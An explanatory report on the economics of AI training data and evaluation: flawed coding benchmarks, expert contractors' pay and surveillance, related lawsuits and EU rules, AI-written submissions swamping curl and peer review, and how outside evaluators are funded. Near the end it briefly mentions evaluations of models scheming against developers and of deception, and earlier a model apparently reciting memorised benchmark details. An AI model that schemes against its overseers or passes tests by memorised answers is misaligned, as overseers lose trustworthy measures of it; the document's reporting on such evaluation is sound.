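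In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, they required a new function to have the name `get_annotation`, which appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

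The first developers need not have been especially careless to miss these flaws. OpenAI had discarded about 1,160 of the 1,699 problems, leaving about 540. If flaws were equally common among the few dozen remaining problems it didn't use, the developers let about 88 flawed problems through. If every discarded problem was flawed, three developers together missed about 7 per cent of the flawed problems. Each would have missed about 41 per cent if their errors were independent. Both percentages would be higher if some of the discarded problems were fine.

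The auditors also had an advantage over the first developers because they could see the solutions that models had written. A developer who reads a description next to the accepted solution may find the name `get_annotation` natural and miss the flaw, which becomes obvious when a working solution with a different name fails.

For the same reason, the audit was bad at finding tests that were too easy. If a test let faulty solutions pass, o3 would probably have appeared to solve the problem consistently, and the problem wouldn't have been among the 138. So at least 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed.

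If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, which it must have seen in training. By then the scores partly measured how much models had memorised. OpenAI stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

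OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 per cent of the set, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 per cent. More tasks may be broken, because the engineers did not review the 445 that the filter passed.

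### Who checks the checkers?

Each of these audits could itself be audited, but hiring more senior people is not enough. Without evidence beyond the reviewers' own judgment, another review mostly adds another opinion. The later reviewers of SWE-bench Verified found so much partly because they had better evidence from real solutions that had failed. FutureHouse could appeal to published research. A buyer can also train a model with and without a vendor's data, as Chinese companies do, and get a result that doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion.

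Rare specialities often lack both the evidence and the reviewers needed to check an expert's work. The person who wrote a question about an obscure group of parasites may be one of a dozen people in the world who can tell whether the answer is right. The others may be her co-authors or rivals, and may have no interest in working for a data vendor. A biologist from a neighbouring field can check that the question is clear and the reasoning is consistent, but will probably miss a confidently stated mistake.

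Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions unsettled and labelled each with the kind of expert it needs. Among the questions that failed their first check, they could decide whether the answer was right in almost every case in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but they were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in engineering and the humanities. They attempted repairs only in fields where they thought someone else could reproduce the result, so the difference partly reflects which fields they chose to work on.

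A company that drops every question it can't check will end up with little training data from fields where checking is hard. It can keep more of these questions by asking the author for sources and a full derivation that a specialist in a neighbouring field could follow, though this makes each question slower and more expensive to write. It should also be careful with majority votes. When two reviewers from nearby fields approve an answer and a third objects, the third may be the only one who knows the subject, and reading the objection costs much less than commissioning another review.

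## What are the terms of the work, and which costs fall on the workers?

Software that captures a contractor's screen can help a vendor check who did the work and how long it took. It also affects how many of the contractor's hours the vendor pays for. Most experts have no employment contract, so they aren't paid for the other hours or for the weeks between projects.

### Projects that stop without notice

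Katya, the writer who prepared checklists for Mercor, saw that project pause two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Dzieza says Katya had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Her next offer came at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. A third project was nearly the same as the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find requests that the model failed, in the same amount of time. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, and nearly all of them described the same pattern of rising demands and falling pay.

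Other vendors end work just as abruptly. Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood*, counts 20 contracts with five platforms in eight months. In an extract published by Longreads, she recalls losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, usually when the Slack channel and documents disappeared from her screen. Workers on Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often learn that they have lost their jobs when they find no tasks on their dashboard, which they call "the dash of death".

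Many of the stops happen because AI companies order data in bursts. The pay cuts often come when work resumes. If the client's new instructions make tasks take longer than the vendor assumed when it set its price, the vendor may lower pay or tell people to work faster. The vendor also benefits from having too many people on call, since idle contractors cost it nothing and will rush to finish a batch before someone else does. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that vendors withhold information from workers because AI companies withhold it from vendors. Sometimes a sale falls through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it.

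Mercor says it gives as much notice as it can. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. This explanation is partly fair, since the contracts promise no hours, but Mercor had told some workers how long a project would last and then ended it early.

The same terms suit some people. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal reports, in an article reproduced in *The Newest Gig Economy*, that Sara Kubik, an attorney with her own practice, trains models during slow months and finds it rewarding. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a journalist who lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising AI-written news articles and says it has improved his own writing. One playwright told Dzieza they were making $10,000 a month.

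Neither article draws on a random sample of workers, so they can't show how common each experience is. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, while confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal keep others quiet. The accounts suggest that how much a worker suffers when a project stops depends largely on their other income. Kubik can go back to her clients, but Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's article, had no other income.

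### Which hours count

Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work. The program on Chris's computer, Insightful, tracked his time to the second. If he didn't type for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as "unproductive", though its policy requires human review first.

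Tasks also have target times. Chris saw colleagues mention on Slack that a difficult task had taken too long, and by the next day some of them were gone. He began turning Insightful off while he read instructions, and if he still went over the target, he finished the task unpaid. A retail expert had her target cut from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She also turned the tracker off, and she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make it sound more human.

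Unrecorded hours can also mislead the vendor. If experts record three and a half hours for tasks that take five, the time target looks realistic, and the vendor may use it to price the next order. The vendor may also get more chatbot-written work, which the tracker was meant to prevent. A longer target would cost more per task but might produce better data.

A lawsuit accuses Surge of not paying workers for the extensive training and tests they complete before joining a project, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*. Clarkson Law Firm, which is behind the suit, says in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that workers told it about tasks that paid nothing if they missed a time limit.

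Vendors can also withhold pay for finished work. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding* summarises a Business Insider report in which five contractors on OpenAI projects said Handshake had suspended their accounts without warning around the turn of the year. Four of them said they hadn't been paid. Handshake told one of them that the possible reasons included "discrepancies" in their credentials. A vendor has good reason to reject work by someone who lied about their credentials, but an honest worker needs to know what the discrepancy is in order to correct it.

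A hypothetical example shows how unpaid time changes a wage. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour for 20 counted hours in a week, and spends another 10 hours on tests, training and waiting for tasks:

$$\frac{20 \times \$60}{20 + 10} = \$40 \text{ an hour}$$

The vendor can truthfully advertise $60 an hour, but the expert earns $40 for each hour the job takes up, because some of that time is unpaid. In the United States a contractor also pays the employer's share of payroll taxes, about 7 per cent of earnings, which brings the $40 down to around $37. Contractors get no paid leave, overtime pay or unemployment benefits from the vendor, and usually have to arrange their own health insurance.

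Whether waiting time should count in full depends on what the expert can do in the meantime. An attorney who checks for new tasks between clients loses little. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, would see tasks arrive at seven in the evening and work as many hours as she could before bed, because other workers would take any she left. She couldn't easily have used the earlier hours for another job, since she didn't know when tasks would come.

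### Mercor's pay cut

Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, had lost 85 per cent of her usual work when she joined a Mercor project for Meta. She and about 5,000 others tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In early November 2025 Mercor announced that the project was ending because of "scope changes", although it had told workers to expect the project to last until the end of the year. They then received an email invitation to a project called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

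Mercor had deleted most of the chat channels, including the one for support, and workers could no longer send each other direct messages. When someone emailed support, the message went by mistake to more than a thousand people, who began replying to everyone on it.

Mercor said that the new project would offer "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours, according to *Mercor's $10B Business*, a summary of press reports. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 an hour would need to work just over 39 hours at $16 to earn the same $630. Working more hours could protect a person's weekly income, but only if there were enough tasks and the person had the time.

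The new rate was also below California's minimum wage, which was $16.50 in 2025. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor wouldn't recruit for the project in states where the minimum was higher than $16, but that workers in those states who were already on the project could stay. Paying them the new rate would be legal only if they really were independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage.

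Tagging videos takes little professional knowledge, so the pay cut isn't evidence that pay for radiologists or tax lawyers is falling. But many of the people tagging them had professional skills. Katya was also invited to Nova while her main project was paused, but she decided to apply for a job at a coffee shop instead.

### Confidentiality and ownership

A contractor who works for an AI company through a vendor often can't say so, even to a colleague. Projects have code names, and workers who discuss them online sometimes invent a second name to hide the first. One Mercor agreement lets workers describe their work only in general terms, such as having provided expertise in a field "to improve models for a top AI lab".

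The secrecy helps AI companies hide their models' weaknesses from rivals, but also makes it harder for workers to ask for a higher rate. An expert who has written 200 good rubrics can't show them to the next vendor or name the company that used them, so she may have to start again with the entry test. Matthew McMullen, a strategy executive who has worked in the data industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that for the AI companies "this silence is like their pricing power". A less strict rule could let vendors certify a worker's experience without revealing the client or the task.

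Businesses commonly own what they pay people to make, such as the experts' rubrics and replies. Rights to work the experts did before joining are more contentious. Laura Kittel, an academic, read her Mercor contract as granting free use of her past and future papers if they might benefit an unnamed client. When she asked for a change, Mercor's AI assistant, "Melvin", replied that she could accept the contract as it was or turn it down.

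Mercor told the Journal that the clause covers a person's own writing or code only if they choose to use it in a project. Under that interpretation, a professor who pastes a table from her textbook into a rubric gives Mercor rights to the table but not to the rest of the book. In a dispute, a court would look first at the contract's wording, so an expert with valuable unpublished work would be safer getting Mercor's interpretation in writing or keeping that work out of the project.

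### The lawsuits in California

If these contractors are legally employees, vendors owe them many of the things that they now go without, including a minimum wage and pay for training. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by a law firm that represents workers, sets out the three parts:

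- (A) The company doesn't control or direct how the person does the work, either in the contract or in practice.
- (B) The work is outside the company's usual business.
- (C) The person has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A data vendor will probably find B the hardest to prove, because it sells the data its contractors produce. It might argue that its business is matching experts with clients, but that is less convincing if it also sets target times and reviews the work. Monitoring software makes A harder to prove too. An attorney like Kubik, who has her own practice, may satisfy C, but the vendor must still prove A and B.

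The law is less clear for some of the best-paid experts. California exempts licensed lawyers, accountants, engineers and certain other professionals from the ABC test when they are practising their profession, and applies an older, more flexible test instead. A vendor could argue that a lawyer who grades a model's memos is practising law, but the lawyer could answer that she has no client and gives no legal advice.

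The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued in December 2024, alleging that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 people share the money, each will get an average of $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

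The settlement means that this case won't produce a ruling on whether Scale's workers were employees. In another suit against Scale, workers on its Outlier platform said that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that a former worker in New York sued over unpaid wages in May 2025, on the same day that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company. Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, ‘Hidden Workforce’* (2026) mentions suits still pending in a California court in July 2026 against a "Meta-owned startup", presumably Scale.

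Clarkson sued Surge in May 2025 with similar claims. When Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, only Scale was settling. By then, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. According to one of the suits, a man accepted a project and then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform. In May 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reported a suit on behalf of more than 30,000 people against a start-up that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a description that fits Mercor.

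Even if the workers win, the jobs might leave California. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, compares the vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago, but points out that a ride-hailing company needs drivers in the city where its passengers are. A data vendor can recruit elsewhere, though it would be harder to find experts in California tax law that way than people to tag videos.

### European rules on platforms and monitoring

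The European Union's Platform Work Directive, best known as a law about delivery riders and drivers, also covers work done entirely online. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It applies to companies that organise paid work by individuals at a client's request, operate at least partly by electronic means, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the person works in the EU.

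Most vendors that give experts tasks through a website and track their time seem to fit that definition. But the directive presumes that the experts are employees only when the facts show that the platform controls and directs their work. Each country applies its own law to decide what counts as control, and the platform can try to prove that the person is self-employed. A physician who grades answers for three hours a month, whenever she likes, may well remain a contractor.

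Other parts of the directive also protect self-employed people, and several address complaints that American workers have made. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also explain any refusal to pay. It may not collect personal data while the person isn't working or offering to work, and it must let workers contact one another privately. However, the directive might do little about the most common complaint, because ending a project while leaving everyone's account open may not count as closing an account.

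Privacy law already limits monitoring. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints describe up to 19 trackers on Outlier, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could turn the recordings into a video of the whole work session. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, adds that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook allegedly ran while people worked. Such code normally serves advertising, so it is hard to see how it would help check hours.

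Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm, and according to the complaints, Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. Scale has a reason to check who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, with advertisements that show an Outlier dashboard. If someone buys an account, neither the vendor nor the AI company knows who is grading the answers.

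Scale says it discloses its practices and contributors must consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). EU law accepts consent only when people can refuse without suffering for it. If a worker who refuses gets no tasks, Scale may need another legal basis for the tracking, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. It would then have to show that it collects no more data than that purpose requires.

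### The lower-paid work that remains

Expert projects still depend on simpler work. A voice actor may record conversations to train a model, but someone else has to mark where each speaker starts and stops. Ernest, a former online tutor, does this to the millisecond, with the audio slowed to a tenth of normal speed. Other workers transcribe speech, tag images or remove harmful text. AI companies and their vendors have long sent much of this work to countries with lower wages, including Kenya, the Philippines and India.

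Contractors in the Philippines can earn a small fraction of an expert's rate, and they have even less power to dispute their pay. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 people there who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished.

In Kenya, much of the work went through Sama, an American company founded as a non-profit to bring digital jobs to poor countries. Workers there earned less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. One worker described the experience as torture. The filter may also spare a physician who grades ChatGPT's medical advice for $150 an hour from having to read such material.

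Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, lost his job in 2019 after he organised a strike. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging trauma, pay as low as $1.50 an hour and interference with attempts to form a union. Sama denied wrongdoing. In 2023 about 150 workers from several outsourcing firms voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union.

Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, after reports that Sama's workers had seen private footage from Meta's camera glasses, including footage of people having sex. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards. In April, Sama dismissed more than 1,000 workers in Kenya. On 9 November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) revealed a letter in which Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets.

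The letter blames the lawsuits, but losing a customer as large as Meta must have hurt the company too. The closure won't reduce AI companies' need for labelling, and they can order it from a firm in another country. People with claims against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left. Motaung and some of his former colleagues have a better chance of being paid if they win, because they also sued Meta, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that the cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya.

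## Who pays for checking done outside the AI companies?

Contractors can negotiate their rate because someone has agreed to pay them, but many other people check AI-written work that nobody hired them to check. They receive it as bug reports or journal submissions, and they read it because any report or submission they ignore might be correct.

### Bug reports, papers and proofs

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on, paid people who reported security flaws until the end of January 2026. Shortly before the payments ended, ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reported that curl had received 20 submissions since the start of the year, and seven within 16 hours.

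Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had explained in a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, that three or four people look at each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. At that rate, seven reports take between 10 and 84 hours of work in total. The bad ones read plausibly, and trying to reproduce them takes a lot of effort before they turn out to be nonsense, according to heise online's *curl*.

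Stenberg tried gentler measures first, according to LWN. He added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice that ended the payments, which says that a bounty gives people too strong a reason to "make up" problems.

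AI also helps curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg can point to over a hundred useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A ban on AI would have prevented those reports if people had obeyed it. Ending the bounty also has a drawback, because people who find real flaws no longer get paid.

Academic reviewing took a great deal of time long before chatbots could write a paper. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020, nearly all of them unpaid. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, received about 9,000 papers in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from AI-written text and how much from researchers entering the field.

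Some reviewers now have a chatbot write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were entirely AI-generated. Even if the detector is somewhat wrong, many authors waited months for comments they could have generated themselves in a minute.

Mathematicians face the same problem with proofs. In the Erdős trial, they had to grade 200 answers from an AI system to find 13 that correctly solved the intended problem. Those graders were working on their own research project, but OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers to the whole profession in October 2026. If a specialist needed ten hours for each paper, reading them all once would take about three and a half years of full-time work.

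### Why the reader bears the cost

Someone hoping for a reward will send in a piece of work if the expected reward exceeds the cost of producing it:

$$pR > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $R$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost of writing the submission. The formula omits the reader's time because the sender doesn't pay for it.

This used to matter less, because writing a plausible report took effort. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, and a report takes 20 hours of work that the sender values at $30 an hour. The report is worth writing only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of success. If a chatbot can write it for $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A project that received only reports of that quality would have to read 1,000 of them, on average, to find one real flaw, which would take its team 5,000 hours at five hours per report.

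Most reports are better than that, and some senders care about their reputation or the software. But the effort of writing a report used to filter out bad submissions before anyone had to read them, and now it filters out very few.

Volunteers can't raise their prices as a data vendor would. They can read less carefully or stop, and either way some good work goes unread.

### What might reduce the flood

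By ending its bounty, curl set the financial part of $R$ to zero. A refundable deposit would keep the reward but make bad reports expensive. Suppose that the sender pays $50 and gets it back if the flaw is real. A report that costs $1 to write is then worth sending only if:

$$1{,}000\,p > 1 + 50\,(1-p) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p > 4.9\%$$

A $50 deposit raises the threshold from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a flaw risks losing only $5 on average. But $50 is a lot of money in some countries, and the project has to handle payments and disputes about refunds. A deposit is also much less suitable for a project that relies on goodwill than for one that pays rewards.

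Conferences have begun to try charging authors. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI announced a $100 fee for each additional paper from authors who submit several, to support reviewing. If three reviewers spend four hours each on a paper, $100 comes to about $8 an hour, so the fee is better suited to discouraging extra submissions than to paying reviewers.

Unlike fees, limits on the number or type of submissions don't exclude people who can't pay. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. This reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators but shifts some of it to journals. A limit per person also requires knowing who each submitter is, and curl didn't know that.

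Journals could make authors pay for most of the checking by requiring a machine-checked proof. The check itself is now quick (28 minutes for the Riemann proof), but someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the paper's main theorem, which in OpenAI's release it sometimes was not. Editors would also still spend time on valid proofs of dull theorems. The nearest equivalent for a security report is a short program that triggers the flaw, which the maintainers can run in a sealed-off copy of the software. This would catch invented flaws but would not settle whether a real one is dangerous. Passing tests is not enough for ordinary code either, since METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed.

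AI screening addresses the imbalance most directly, because it reduces the effort of reading reports as well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are good, and a model rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. The maintainers then read 140 reports instead of 1,000, but miss five real flaws. Losing five good papers may be tolerable for a conference, given how often its reviewers reject good ones anyway, but missing five flaws in software that a hospital runs could be much worse. Senders can also run the same model and revise their reports until they pass.

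### Checking that somebody funds

Paying outside checkers means they don't have to work for free, but they may then have to please whoever pays them. The table compares several funding arrangements in use by late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the material or results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | OpenAI, for the original 300 questions | OpenAI owns those questions | Its developer, Epoch AI, and OpenAI |
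| Arena, a public voting site | Users vote for free, and AI companies buy evaluations | Arena collects the votes | Arena, though companies can test unreleased models privately |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement with the company | OpenAI has reported some findings in its own documents |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and office space from Anthropic | Anthropic decides what is confidential | METR, after redactions |
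| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic, alongside Accenture's own investment | No settled standard | No settled standard |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only |

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, the non-profit behind it, paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000, before reviewing and testing.

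OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, but many people learned this late. The first version of the FrontierMath paper, from 7 November 2024, didn't mention the company, and Epoch hadn't clearly told the contributing mathematicians who was funding their work or who would see it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. A new version of the paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, according to a timeline by the forum user bruce.

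The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In reply, Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a founder of Mechanize, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One commenter advised putting the agreement in writing. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a set of 50.

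OpenAI had a clear conflict of interest because it owned the exam on which it was reporting a very strong result. A rival without access couldn't prepare equally well, and outsiders had to trust OpenAI's account of how it had used the answers. This doesn't mean that OpenAI cheated, and Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from having tests their models haven't seen.

Epoch offered the 50 withheld problems as a safeguard, but they weren't ready when the controversy began. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions, though not the solutions. A company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them.

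Fifty problems are also too few to catch anything but blatant cheating. Suppose that a model would honestly solve 25 per cent of both the 250 problems OpenAI can see in full and the 50 others. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 6.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Chance alone could therefore produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so a company that gained 10 points by training on the answers could easily go unnoticed. Testing several models from the same company or using a larger withheld set would give somewhat better evidence.

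A paying customer can also influence which mistakes get fixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, and it lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. An AI company has good reason to report a benchmark error that lowers its score and much less reason to report one that raises it. The corrections make the benchmark more useful to everyone, as long as Epoch looks for both kinds of error.

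### Votes from the public

On Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Users get free access to leading models, and the site turns their votes into a public ranking. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so it has a reason to please them.

Hiding the models' names until after the vote protects against brand loyalty, but it doesn't stop companies from entering many versions of a model and revealing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will land about 20 points above its true level on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove this advantage, but the company would still benefit from having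 learned what the voters like.

Arena replied that any company could test unreleased models and that its policy was public. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because a large company can afford to test more versions than a small one.

The voters aren't a sample of any profession, so their preferences may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. The general readers in the prose study, for example, didn't mind the clichés that put off trained writers.

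### Governments and donors

A government institute doesn't need an AI company's money. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model and said it had given assessors early versions. But it reported their findings in its own documents only "where possible and relevant". Governments have conflicts of interest too, because they want their own countries' AI companies to succeed and often buy from them. A public institute answers to voters and legislators, but this is a safeguard only to the extent that the institute is allowed to tell them what it found.

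Donors fund much of the rest. METR evaluates whether AI companies could lose control of their models. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant it shared with the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million of the roughly $38 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR's other supporters include foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones.

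METR accepts free use of AI companies' models and needs the companies' permission to see anything unreleased. Of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator that upset OpenAI or Anthropic badly enough could still test their public products but might not be invited back to examine the next model before release.

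Epoch relies mainly on donations too. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has given it almost $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch also lists collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It says it chooses projects partly by whether it will have full editorial independence, and it discloses its sponsors, a practice that matters more after FrontierMath.

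Philanthropic money can also come with ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it would then have more money in the scenarios where its work mattered most. These ties are much weaker than a direct payment for a particular result, and disclosure lets readers judge them.

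### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Such evaluators can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, instead of receiving a finished version for a few weeks.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

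Under these terms, METR has not always been able to publish its evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had affected the evidence and list much of what was missing, but readers can't check most of its reasons. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

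METR has also used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be one, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and it works in a research centre that also hosts such staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its November review is evidence that the ties don't keep it from criticising Anthropic. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and a company can easily tolerate criticism that doesn't oblige it to do anything.

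Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic's other large partner, has a more conventional conflict of interest. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence, including financial independence, among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but it is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and its staff would be reporting on a company that is its supplier, customer and business partner.

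OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, will have six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed:

- OpenAI pays for computing but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff, and it approves which staff may take part.
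- Transluce must report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

The restriction on internal models is probably the most serious. An unreleased model that misbehaves could do damage inside the company before the public has heard of it, and Transluce could report the misbehaviour only to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the foundation's own board.

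Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

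Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will study what happens inside OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like" contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

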